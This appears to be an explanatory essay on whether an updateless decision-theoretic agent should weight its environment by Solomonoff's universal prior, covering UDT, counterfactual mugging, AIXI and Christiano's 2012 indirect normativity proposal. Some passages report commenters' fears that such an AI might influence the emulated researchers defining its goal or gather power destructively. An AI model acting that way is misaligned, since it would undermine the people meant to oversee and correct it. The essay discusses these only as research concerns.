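# Should an updateless agent assume that its environment is drawn from a universal prior?

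## What are updateless decision theory and the universal prior?

In standard decision theory, an agent that is uncertain about its situation starts with a prior, a set of weights over the ways the world might be, and revises those weights by Bayes' theorem each time it observes something. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the revised weights. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) never revises its weights. It adopts the policy, meaning a mapping from every possible observation to an action, that has the highest expected utility under its prior.

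An updateless agent's choices depend so heavily on its starting weights that a proponent of UDT should explain where those weights come from. The best-known general-purpose candidate is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 as part of a mathematical theory of induction. It represents possible sources of data as computer programs and gives each program of n bits the weight 2^(-n), so sources with shorter descriptions get more weight. Solomonoff designed it for a predictor that updates, which leaves the question of whether it also suits an agent that never does.

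### How an updateless agent chooses

UDT originated in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post by Wei Dai (2009) on the online forum LessWrong. Dai describes the agent as an algorithm with source code S. It receives a string of bits X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. To compare possible outputs, the agent needs to know what follows if S returns each of them on input X.

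Dai first considers pure computation. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y, and the rest of its run will depend on Y. Some programs never call S but contain a different routine that provably gives the same output on the same input, so the choice of Y also determines what that routine returns. This second kind of dependence matters when someone else runs a copy of the agent or predicts it by another method.

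The physical universe enters as one more program, a world program, which somewhere in its course runs S. Since the agent does not know which program its universe corresponds to, Dai equips it with a list P1, P2, … of world programs that it cares about. Each of these can run in different ways, partly depending on what S returns. Write E1 for a complete run, or execution history, of P1, E2 for one of P2, and so on. A utility function U scores the whole vector ⟨E1, E2, …⟩. On receiving X, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over such vectors for each possible output Y, and returns the output that maximises

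Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).

Dai acknowledges two unsolved problems in this design. The first is that the distribution P_Y comes from a "mathematical intuition" that works as a black box, because the agent faces logical uncertainty, meaning it may know the full text of a world program and still be unable to work out what the program does. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, still describes logical uncertainty as lacking a proper formal theory. The second problem is how to translate preferences about a physical world into preferences about program runs.

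A utility function over whole vectors is more general than most cases require. If what the agent wants from P1 does not depend on what happens in P2, its preferences split into a weight for each program and a separate utility for each program's run:

U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = w1·u1(E1) + w2·u2(E2) + …

The dispute over the universal prior is a dispute about w1, w2 and the rest. Dai's post does not fix them. The programmer codes the list of programs into S, and the default that Dai suggests for it, the collection of all mathematical structures, comes with no rule for weighing one structure against another. The universal prior would supply the rule: set each w to 2^(-n), where n is the length of the world program in bits. (One can read such a weight as a degree of belief or as a measure of how much the agent cares about that world, and Dai's phrasing allows both.)

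The agent never sets the weight of a refuted world to zero or rescales the others, because it doesn't need to. If a world program never feeds X to S, or to anything logically tied to S, then the program runs the same way whatever S returns on X. It therefore adds the same amount to the score of every option and doesn't affect which one scores highest.

One of Dai's examples shows how closely an updateless agent can match ordinary Bayesian reasoning. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and a program draws them one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red and receives a logarithmic score. The agent gives equal weight to every order in which the balls might come out and never changes those weights. Its best policy is still to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red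 ball and 3/8 after two. An updating agent would state the same probabilities. The agent is updateless in that its weights stay fixed, but its behaviour can respond to evidence at every step because the policy it chose at the outset specifies how to respond.

In the 2009 version, the agent chooses its output only for the input it has received. In 2010 Dai noticed that this can go wrong and proposed UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses its entire policy at once. An example on LessWrong involves a coin flip. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to its counterpart saying $10. If the agent treats the counterpart's answer as independent of its own, asking for $10 is worth 10q and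 asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so it asks for $10 whenever q exceeds two thirds. Both versions of the agent can settle on $10 because each expects the other to say it. UDT 1.1 instead compares the four possible policies directly. The two that give different answers earn nothing, "always $10" earns $10 and "always $20" earns $20, so the agent picks "always $20".

A better guess about the counterpart would solve that case, but Dai's own example is harder to solve this way. Two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must each choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 only if their choices differ. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will make the same choice, both options look worthless. If it assumes that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, both options look equally good, so it may as well take A. Copy 2 reasons identically and also takes A, so they get nothing. Under UDT 1.1, each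 copy considers all four mappings from number to letter and finds the two that win. Both copies break the tie in the same way, so they select the same mapping, and each takes the letter it assigns to its own number.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the difference compactly. In UDT 1 the mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, E), the probability of the combined history E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. In UDT 1.1 it is M(f, E), where f is a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. The agent computes

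EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

for each f, keeps the best one, f*, and on receiving X returns f*(X). No input appears anywhere in this calculation, so the agent could do it once, before it has observed anything, and afterwards merely look up its answers. As a practical procedure it is hopeless: with a twenty-bit input and a yes-or-no output there are already 2^1,048,576 policies to compare. As a definition of what the agent aims at, it is clean, and UDT below means this corrected version.

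### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging*, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov published in 2009, shows most clearly how updating differs from not updating. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict the agent's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money.

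Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Dai writes the case as a small world program in which the agent starts with $100 and the sides of the coin are swapped. An agent that pays ends up with either $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses keeps its $100 either way. Paying is again better by $4,950, so a UDT agent pays.

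The updateless agent pays although it knows that it has lost the toss. Nesov rules out two other reasons to pay. The coin may be deterministic, so that no twin collects the prize in a parallel branch, and the agent will never meet Omega again. An agent that updates on "tails" gives the heads branch no weight, compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. According to LessWrong, both leading decision theories recommend refusing once Omega has asked. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best causal effects, and evidential decision theory the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Yet an agent that follows either theory would agree to pay if someone offered it a binding commitment early enough. The causal agent would need the offer before Omega scans it to make the prediction, and the evidential agent before it learns how the coin fell. An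 agent that takes seriously the possibility of being the simulation inside Omega's prediction may also find a reason to pay without giving up on updating.

Defenders of paying argue that an agent which wishes it had committed itself should act as if it had. Otherwise, they say, it will spend effort on binding its future self and will do badly whenever it had no chance to do so. Their opponents answer that the agent in front of Omega gets nothing for its $100 and knows it. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree on whether a choice should be based on the agent's starting weights or on what it knows at the time. A calculation can't settle this if it already assumes one of the two.

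The choices of an agent that does side with its starting weights depend heavily on what those weights are. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a mirror image of Omega named No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's starting weights give No-mega the probability p and Omega the probability 1 − p, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. One reader objected that No-mega is no longer worth considering once Omega has turned up. Another replied that an updateless agent does not dismiss No-mega on that evidence. If its starting weights favoured No-mega, it will refuse Omega even after Omega appears. Evidence may outweigh an updating agent's bad starting weights, but it can do so for a UDT agent only if, as with the urn, what happens in the worlds that the evidence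 would have ruled out does not depend on the agent's present choice.

### The universal prior

The universal prior is an attempt to choose starting weights without knowing anything about the world in advance. Take a universal computer, the reference machine, and feed it an endless input of fair coin flips. A particular program p of |p| bits will stand at the beginning of this input with probability 2^(-|p|). The prior probability of a data string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

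M(x) = Σ 2^(-|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

To avoid double counting, Solomonoff (*Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, 2008) includes a program p in the sum only if removing p's last bit would stop it from producing x. The prior's values depend on the choice of reference machine, and no computer can calculate them exactly.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of one 10 bits longer, and about a million times the weight of one 20 bits longer. Suppose the data so far are 0101…01, a thousand digits long. One program prints 01 forever. A second prints 01 five hundred times and then zeros forever, and it is, say, 10 bits longer because it has to contain the stopping point. Both fit the data, but the difference in length makes the odds between them 1,024 to 1 in favour of the pattern continuing. Priors under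 which past regularities are likely to continue are called inductive priors, and the universal prior is only one of them.

Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). Solomonoff corrects this by rescaling them so that the probabilities of the next bit being 0 or 1 add up to 1. The results below concern the rescaled version.

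An equivalent way to think of the prior, up to constant factors, is as a weighted average over possible sources of data. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write it as

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), with w(ν) proportional to 2^(-K(ν)).

Here ν is a source whose output may be random, ν(x) is the probability that the output begins with x, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes the source. A source's weight depends on the length of this program. A fair coin has a high weight because "toss a fair coin" is a short description, even though no program can compress the coin's output.

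The main reason for taking this prior seriously is a theorem that Solomonoff proved in 1978. Let the true source be μ, and let it emit one bit after another. At each step, take the probability that the universal predictor gives to the next bit being 1, subtract the probability that μ gives it, and square the difference. Add up these squares over the whole infinite sequence. The expected total is at most

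(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

apart from an additive constant that depends on the reference machine. The proof is short, and most of it is visible in Marcus Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*:

1. The weighted average contains μ as one of its terms, so ξ(x) is at least 2^(-K(μ)) · μ(x), for every string x of any length.
2. Taking logarithms, ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is therefore never more than K(μ) · ln 2, however long the data grow.
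3. The expected value of this logarithm breaks up into one non-negative term per step, the relative entropy between the true and the predicted probabilities for the next bit. All these terms together have to fit within the fixed budget K(μ) · ln 2.
4. At each step the squared error is at most half the relative entropy, which gives the result.

For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total is at most about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the expected number of errors at least that large is below 1,400 in an infinite sequence. For errors of at least 0.1, the limit is about 35,000. (Li and Teng count the squared error on both symbols, 0 and 1, which doubles the total.) *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows that, for sources without randomness, the probabilities the predictor assigns to the wrong next symbol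 add up to at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true source. With a weight of 2^(-1000), the limit is about 693.

The argument uses the particular weights 2^(-K) only in the last substitution. Any weighted average that gives the true source a positive weight w has an error budget of the order of ln(1/w). The universal prior adds breadth, because it gives positive weight to every source that a computer can simulate, with an error budget proportional to the length of the source's description. A defender of the universal prior therefore has to explain why that breadth matters, since an agent with a narrower prior that happened to include the true source would learn as well, and perhaps faster.

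Two limits on the theorem affect how an agent can use it. It bounds the total error but not when the errors occur, so a predictor that has been right for a million steps may still make most of the errors the bound allows. The bound also applies to the whole source, including parts that have not yet appeared in the data. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that has answered many questions about algebra and then suddenly gets questions about linguistics. Its errors jump, and the theorem still holds only because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description, which allows a larger total error.

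The third limit is that real predictors can only approximate the universal one. Li and Teng recently asked how much of the guarantee survives if a predictor's expected logarithmic loss, averaged over the prior, exceeds the ideal by at most η bits. Their bound is of order K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ), and they proved that for infinitely many sources some predictor within this margin does that badly. If η is a thousandth of a bit and the source has a complexity of only 30 bits, the second term is already about a million. Their proof uses a predictor that copies the ideal one except after some history that the prior considers extremely unlikely, where it guesses 50-50. This adds almost nothing to its average loss, but in a world that produces that history, the predictor keeps guessing for a very long time. Averaged over sources according to the prior, the extra error is only of order η. This is reassuring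 for an agent whose world is a typical draw from the prior, but offers little reassurance to other agents.

### What the weights attach to

"The environment is drawn from a universal prior" can mean at least three different things, because authors have used the 2^(-n) rule to weight different kinds of objects.

UDT most naturally assigns weights to world programs, each of which generates an entire universe. A 500-bit world program gets weight 2^(-500), and its universe may contain one copy of the agent, several, or none. The program does not have to output the agent's observations, or anything at all, because the agent's utility depends on what happens during the run. A UDT calculation therefore uses the universal prior's rule for weighting programs, but not the formula for M(x), which sums over programs that output given data.

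Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that extends Solomonoff's predictor to action. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes the agent and its environment as taking turns, with the agent sending an action and the environment returning an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI starts with a weight of 2^(-K(ν)) on every environment ν in a universal class and updates these weights on the history so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected sum of discounted future rewards, assuming that it will also choose optimally later. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior.

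Such an environment interacts with the agent only by receiving actions and returning percepts. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes these two channels as the input and output tapes of a machine. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because no event in the environment can overwrite its policy.

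This setup also excludes the counterfactual mugging, because an AIXI environment responds to the actions the agent has actually sent, whereas Omega responds to what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way. Without Omega and similar predictors, the policy that looks best at the start prescribes the same actions that look best after updating, so UDT's objection to updating does not apply.

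A third approach puts the weights on the data of a single observer. For Solomonoff's predictor this is simply the definition of M(x). UDASSA, which stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", turns it into a theory of anthropics, the study of how to reason about which observer one is. Dai came up with the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. Advocates usually assume that the shortest program for an observer's experiences has two parts, one that generates a world and one that locates the observer in it and reads off what they perceive. Suppose that the world takes 400 bits, and that finding one inhabitant takes 50 more and finding another takes 60. Then the first inhabitant's experiences get 1,024 times the weight of the second's, although the two share a world. Weights on world programs contain no such term. Both people live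 in a world of weight 2^(-400), and the length of their addresses makes no difference. (The neat split into two parts is itself an assumption, since a shorter program might generate world and address together.)

The arguments for and against a universal prior differ in which of these objects they concern. Several originated with Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who posed the question in its present form in 2012.

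| Argument | What it weighs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agent needs a prior of this kind even to know how to build infrastructure | World programs | The agent compares policies by what they bring about in the world |
| The universal prior guarantees successful learning | One observer's data | Solomonoff's theorem compares probabilities for the next symbol in a stream |
| The weights express what the agent cares about | World programs | They multiply utilities directly, and no observation changes them |
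| The prior has no room for a world that contains the agent | AIXI's environments | The agent stands outside the box and is harder to compute than anything in it |
| The agent could work out where its utility function came from | World programs | The process that produced the agent has to be part of the world |
| Reasoners inside simple worlds could steer the prior's predictions (the malign prior argument) | One observer's data | A program earns its place by what it prints, whatever goes on inside it |
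| The agent would conclude that it lives in a simulation | World programs, or one observer's data under UDASSA | The answer depends on how much the agent's simulated copies count |

Arguments about Solomonoff induction may not apply to UDT. Solomonoff's theorem concerns a predictor that conditions on a stream of data, and a UDT agent does not condition on anything. The theorem supports UDT with universal weights only if the policy with the best score over world programs also acts as a good predictor would. This is true in the urn case but not in the Omega case, where the better policy pays for the sake of an outcome that the agent knows did not occur. The malign prior argument needs a similar step before it counts against UDT with universal weights, because a world program does not gain weight under UDT by printing the right data.

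## Where did the question arise, and what exactly was asked?

The question came out of an attempt to give a powerful AI a goal that nobody knows how to write down. People disagree about what is valuable, and few could state even their own values precisely enough for a computer. One response is to point at the values indirectly. Designers might tell an AI, for example, to pursue whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, which is how EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes the approach. (The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.)

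*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gave this idea a mathematical form. Christiano published the essay on his blog on 21 April and announced it on LessWrong as "Formalizing Value Extrapolation", and the exchange about universal priors took place in the comments on that announcement. He did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He warned readers against running an AI with this goal and thought its main merit was that people could state their objections to it exactly. He had already considered the risks of such definitions in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), published four months earlier.

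### A goal that is a single number

The proposal has two ingredients, H and T. H is a mathematical description of one human brain, in effect an emulation of that person. It is defined as the result of a brute-force search for a model that explains brain-imaging data from the person. (In a related LessWrong discussion, a supporter described a version that searches for the program most likely, under the universal prior, to have produced a long string of bits that a human generated. In that version the prior is part of the goal's definition, separate from anything the AI believes about its surroundings.) T is an idealised computer for the emulated person to use. It could be specified using the textbook definition of a Turing machine with an input tape, or as Python running with unlimited memory.

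H and T describe a person at a terminal with as much time and computing power as they want. Christiano expected this person to start by creating a pleasant place to work and a community to share the work. Its members could be copies of the first person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of Earth-like worlds. The community would then work out what should be done and output a number, U.

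Because the computer is unlimited, the emulated person could accidentally start a program that never halts, and the process would then never produce a number. The definition could include a rule that interrupts any program after, say, a million years, but this cut-off couldn't be permanent, because the community should eventually be able to run computations of any length.

In the 2012 proposal, U is a single number and takes no inputs. Like the millionth digit of π, it has a value fixed by its definition, whether or not anyone ever finds out what it is. One reader understood U as a function that takes a description of the universe and returns a score between 0 and 1, which is closer to what "utility function" usually means. Christiano uses the more familiar form in a later post, *Indirect decision theory*, when he discusses organising a system around maximising the expected value of U(w),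 where w is a world.

It makes sense to ask an updateless AI to make U large, even though U is a fixed number, because the process that defines U can contain the AI. The emulated researchers may simulate the AI, see what it does and choose their output accordingly. In Dai's terms, U is then the result of a program that calls the agent as a subroutine, so the agent's choice helps determine U. Suppose the researchers simulate the AI as it decides whether to clear a forest, and output 1 if they approve of its decision and 0 if they don't. If the AI gives 90 per cent probability to their wanting the forest preserved and 10 per cent to their wanting it cleared, then preserving it has an expected U of 0.9 and clearing it has an expected U of 0.1. Christiano hoped that the researchers could use this dependence to control the AI in detail, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a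 different kind of agent. One reader feared that the AI might use the dependence to influence the researchers.

As another commenter pointed out, an AI with this goal cares only about the computation that H and T define, and not directly about the world its builders live in. Dai's list of world programs therefore has only one entry, so there are no programs to weigh against each other. But the AI still has to act in its builders' world, and it needs beliefs about that world to act well. In Christiano's question, the universal prior is a possible source of those beliefs.

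### Reasoning about an answer without computing it

Nobody expects the AI to run the process that defines U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay on the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. That limit has about 4 × 10^29 digits, so no one will ever count the primes below it, but mathematicians can still estimate how many there are, because the prime number theorem implies that roughly one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers up to the limit is prime. The AI might likewise learn about U without computing it, though there is no comparable theorem about the conclusions that a community of emulated people would reach.

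Some LessWrong readers doubted that an AI could avoid the computation in practice. If the only way to learn about U were to run the process, the AI might use up the universe's resources trying to do so. One reader worried that before the AI had worked out much about its goal, it might use destructive means to gather power and resources, which are useful for almost any goal. Another doubted that an AI with a realistic amount of initial computing power could do anything at all. A supporter replied that a probabilistic answer would be enough. People can make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow, and the supporter saw no reason why a capable AI should be worse at this.

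Mitchell Porter, a regular commenter on LessWrong, objected to the whole approach. He thought it merely outsourced the problem to nonexistent simulated people on nonexistent hardware, and compared it to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon where people would work on global warming. He wanted researchers to study human decision-making directly, find the standards by which people judge their own decisions, and build an AI around a human decision procedure improved by those standards. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that someone has to choose whose brain to emulate, at what age, in which surroundings and for how long, and that each choice could change the outcome.

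Christiano argued for delegating because, with a catastrophe threatening, he thought it better to concentrate on survival and leave the philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule". Other defenders answered Porter's complaint about hardware by saying that the emulation never has to exist. Designers could write the definition of U into an AI that starts out on weak hardware, and the AI would only have to reason about what the process would probably output. This is a fair answer, but it makes the proposal depend entirely on the AI's ability to reason about U.

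Christiano's essay argues that the AI would have this ability. People can't compute U either, but they can be fairly confident that it would be low if the AI tortured humans. If the AI can do any reasoning that people can, it will reach the same conclusion and avoid torture. If it can't, it may still recognise that people are good at predicting one another, and either borrow their methods or ask them.

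One commenter attacked this argument with a modified version of the proposal. It replaces the brain-imaging data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the data but impractical to reverse, and adds an instruction to first recover the data by brute-force search. The new definition picks out the same number as the old one, and people who know where the hash came from still know that torture is probably bad according to U. An AI that has only the formal definition and cannot break the hash has no way to find this out. The commenter concluded that we can't safely assume the AI can do all the reasoning that people can. People's confidence about U rests on knowing how someone produced the definition, and the AI would have to get that knowledge from the world around it.

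### Christiano's comment

Christiano's comment on the universal prior starts from the same hope as the essay, that because people can reason about what the process would output, an AI as intelligent as they are should be able to, perhaps once it realises that it can watch them or ask them questions. To do so, the AI has to understand roughly what is going on in the definition. Christiano noted that this assumes that the process works, and for the reasons people believe it does. He had doubts, and thought it important to ask whether particular models of UDT could make the necessary inferences.

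Christiano called the step from observation to mathematics "sketchy". The AI is supposed to learn about U by observing its surroundings, even though U is a mathematical fact that nothing in those surroundings can alter. Similarly, someone who types 89 × 97 into a calculator and reads 8,633 learns a fact of arithmetic from a physical object, relying on the belief that the calculator works. The AI's inference would take more steps. It might find that its surroundings contain people, that one of them once had a brain scan, and that the scan matches the data in its own goal. It could then infer that H behaves as that person would. Christiano pictured the AI making such inferences by assuming that its environment is drawn from a universal distribution. He saw two ways this could go wrong, which he numbered 1 and 2, and he attached a further question, 1b, to the first.

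Under 1 he asked whether the AI should make this assumption, and whether it will. The answers can differ, since an AI might make an assumption that does not serve its goal, or fail to make one that would. He thought the answer was yes because the AI seems to need "something like this" even to understand how to build infrastructure. A builder has to expect materials and machines to keep behaving as they have. He then added a reservation: "but when U is complicated it isn't clear."

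"Complicated" in this sentence describes the utility definition, not the distribution. The goal "the number of primes below a million" has a very short definition, whereas Christiano's U includes an enormous file of brain data and a search through possible models. The distribution could be the same for both. He therefore doubts whether an agent with a complicated goal has reason to treat its environment as a draw from that distribution, however simple the distribution is. He did not explain in the comment how the goal's complexity would matter.

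The distribution can also cause problems that would remain even if U were very simple. For example, someone has to choose a reference machine and decide what kind of object the weights attach to. In the replies to Christiano, one reader suggested asking the emulated human for the right distribution. Another answered that it wasn't clear what the distribution should be over, or whether an agent should use probability distributions at all.

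Under 1b, Christiano asked whether the AI can learn about its utility function's mathematical properties by reasoning about where the function came from. He considered this likely, "given 1". In the hash example, an AI that can't trace its goal back to the people who wrote it may have no usable evidence about what the goal requires, even though the full definition is in its memory.

Under 2 he supposed that the AI does make the assumption, and he saw a new danger. In that case, he wrote, the AI is living in a simulation, and the simulator may have perverse motives, so the AI should draw very different conclusions from what it observes. He hedged the claim about the simulator's motives but stated flatly that the AI is in a simulation, without arguing for it in the comment.

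The danger under 2 exists only for an AI that makes the assumption discussed under 1. An AI that doesn't make it escapes this route to believing in a simulator, but by Christiano's reasoning it may not know how to build anything, and his grounds for optimism about 1b disappear as well. An AI that does make it can probably trace the origin of its goal, unless it comes to suspect that a simulator has staged the evidence. One can write the chance that the scheme works as

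P(A) · P(not S | A) · P(B | A, not S),

where A means that the AI makes the assumption, S that it concludes that a simulator with perverse motives is deceiving it, and B that it learns enough about U from its goal's origin. Designers who make A more probable raise the first factor, but this achieves little if the second factor is close to zero. The formula treats the assumption as all or nothing, whereas Christiano wrote that the AI needs "something like" it. A weaker inductive prior might be enough for building infrastructure and tracing the goal's origin without leading the AI to believe in a simulator.

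Christiano expected UDT, "properly formulated", to avoid both problems. He gave no proof and did not describe the proper formulation, so his expectation is hard to test: any failure could be blamed on the formulation. He also thought that if UDT did not avoid these problems, researchers would have to deal with them anyway. This is plausible for the basic question under 1 and the simulation worry under 2, because an updateless agent with a simple goal would also need some view of its environment and could also come to believe in a simulator. The reservation about a complicated U is tied more closely to indirect normativity, and so is the question about the goal's origin, since an agent whose goal is to count primes doesn't need to know who gave it that goal.

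## Can an agent learn about its world, or build anything in it, without such a prior?

Christiano accepted the assumption on practical grounds, because an agent seems to need something like it even to understand how to build infrastructure. One way to test this is to give an agent a different prior and work out what it would build.

The obvious alternative is a uniform prior over sequences of observations, which gives all sequences of the same length equal weight. If the observations are bits, a sequence of length t has weight 2^(-t). Suppose an agent with this prior has seen a thousand zeros. That sequence has weight 2^(-1000), and the same sequence with one more zero has weight 2^(-1001). The probability that the next bit is zero is the second weight divided by the first, which is one half. It would still be one half after a million zeros. An agent with this prior is in effect certain that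 a fair coin decides everything it sees, even though the prior looks neutral.

The uniform prior comes from the same formula as the universal one, but with a different machine. In the formula for M(x), a universal computer runs on coin flips. If the machine instead just copies its input to its output, the only program that prints x is x itself, so x gets the weight 2^(-|x|) and past bits carry no information about future ones.

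### What the uniform prior does to a builder

Suppose a structure costs 1 to build and returns 1,000 if it works, which requires all 20 of its parts to behave as such parts always have. An agent with the uniform prior gives each part a probability of one half of behaving this way. The chance that all 20 do is 2^(-20), about one in a million, so the expected return is about 0.001, and building loses almost the whole cost on average. If the agent instead gives each part a probability of 0.999, the chance of success is 0.999^20, or 98 per cent, and building has an expected value of about 979. Building breaks even when the probability per part is about 0.71.

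More experience never moves the first agent towards 0.71. The agent also has no reason to prefer one design to another, since it gives 20 parts made of straw the same chance as 20 made of steel. Christiano was right at least that an agent with no expectation that regularities will continue can't build anything that depends on them.

The same point holds for learning in general, by the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with an example in which someone guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the previous mornings. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one. If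 the 8 histories have equal weights, every method is therefore wrong half the time on average. Expecting a run of good breakfasts to continue works no better on average than expecting it to end.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average when all learning situations are weighted equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this result depends entirely on the equal weights, which amount to an assumption that learning is impossible. They think Wolpert needs to justify that assumption, and they would rather not put probabilities on learning situations at all. An updateless agent can't avoid doing so, because it ranks policies by its weights over possible worlds.

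Unequal weights alone are not enough to make learning possible. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out that some unequal weightings are symmetric enough to give every algorithm the same expected error. They proved that under the universal prior, at least one algorithm beats guessing on average in classification problems where nearly all the answers are already known. They call this result "extremely weak" because it doesn't establish how large the advantage is.

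### How an agent that never updates can act on experience

An updateless agent keeps its starting weights for good, whatever prior it has, but it can still learn that its parts are reliable. Dai's urn example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where an agent with fixed weights matches Bayesian updating, shows why.

The match follows from counting the 252 equally weighted colour sequences that five red and five white balls can produce. A policy has a separate entry for each history, and its entry for "one red ball so far" affects the score only in the 126 sequences that begin with red. In 56 of those, the next ball is also red. A logarithmic score is highest on average when the stated probability equals the actual proportion, so the best entry is 56/126, or 4/9. The other 126 sequences keep their full weight, but this entry doesn't affect the score in them. Dai adds that an agent unable to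 work this out could get close by generating many random mappings from histories to predictions, computing the average score of each, and keeping the best.

If the same agent gave equal weight to all 1,024 sequences of ten colours, not just those with five of each, its best entry would be one half after every history. A policy can respond to evidence only to the extent that the starting weights make future observations depend on past ones.

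The same thing works for building. Suppose the agent gives weight to two worlds. Each part works with probability 0.999 in the first world and one half in the second. The agent starts very pessimistic, giving the first world a weight of only 1 in 10,000. It can test 20 parts without penalty before deciding whether to build with 20 more.

| Policy | Value in the reliable world | Value in the coin-toss world | Weighted total |
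|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always build | 979 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Build only if all 20 tests succeed | 960 | −0.000001 | 0.096 |

The agent picks the third policy, so it builds when all 20 tests succeed, still giving the reliable world a weight of 1 in 10,000. An updating agent would also build, having raised its probability for that world to about 99 per cent. But if the reliable world's weight had been exactly zero, the best policy would have been never to build, and no run of successful tests would have changed what the agent did.

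### Does the prior have to be universal?

An agent can get from one half to 0.999 with a much simpler prior than a universal one. Laplace's inductive prior treats a part's reliability as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely at the start. After n successes and no failures, the probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Two successes give 3/4, already past the break-even point of 0.71, and a thousand give 0.999.

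Laplace's prior would be a poor choice for an agent that had to use it everywhere, though. Suppose a valve opens on every second attempt and has done so a thousand times in a row. The agent has counted as many successes as failures, so it keeps putting the chance of success at about one half and never learns the alternation. A prior that also covered dependence on the previous attempt would fix this, but it would miss the pattern if the valve opened on every prime-numbered attempt. The universal prior gives positive weight to every computable pattern, so nobody has to list them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* says that Solomonoff's method assumes the environment has some structure without specifying which. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) likewise treats a preference for simple answers as enough for learning from data that are in fact simple.

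Even then, the data have to be representative. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen four-digit strings of zeros and ones and label each with its first digit. A learner that picks the simplest rule and has seen only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that the label is always 0, and it will get the other eight wrong. If coin tosses decide which strings it sees, it will very likely find the right rule. A builder with a universal prior could make the same mistake about winter if it had tested its materials only in summer.

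### Outperforming computable agents

The universal prior seems to assume that the world is computable, which is a large assumption. Dai raised this on a mailing list in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). He also argued that no definable prior P can be truly universal. He considered the first object to which P gives less than some tiny probability that has a short name. That description is short, so a universal prior should give the object a fair amount of weight, but by construction P doesn't.

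Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, answered that Solomonoff's prior "isn't trying to assume the universe is computable". He said its purpose is to beat any computable probability distribution that someone might use. If people reason in a computable way, even about things they believe to be uncomputable, their predictions are already in the prior's mixture.

The inequality that opens the proof of Solomonoff's theorem is enough to support him. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses it to show that the total logarithmic loss of a weighted average of predictors exceeds that of any one of them by at most log(1/w), where w is that predictor's weight. For a computable predictor with a weight of 2^(-1000), the excess is at most 1,000 bits, which over a million predictions averages a thousandth of a bit each. This bound holds for any sequence, whereas Solomonoff's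 convergence theorem needs the data to come from a computable source.

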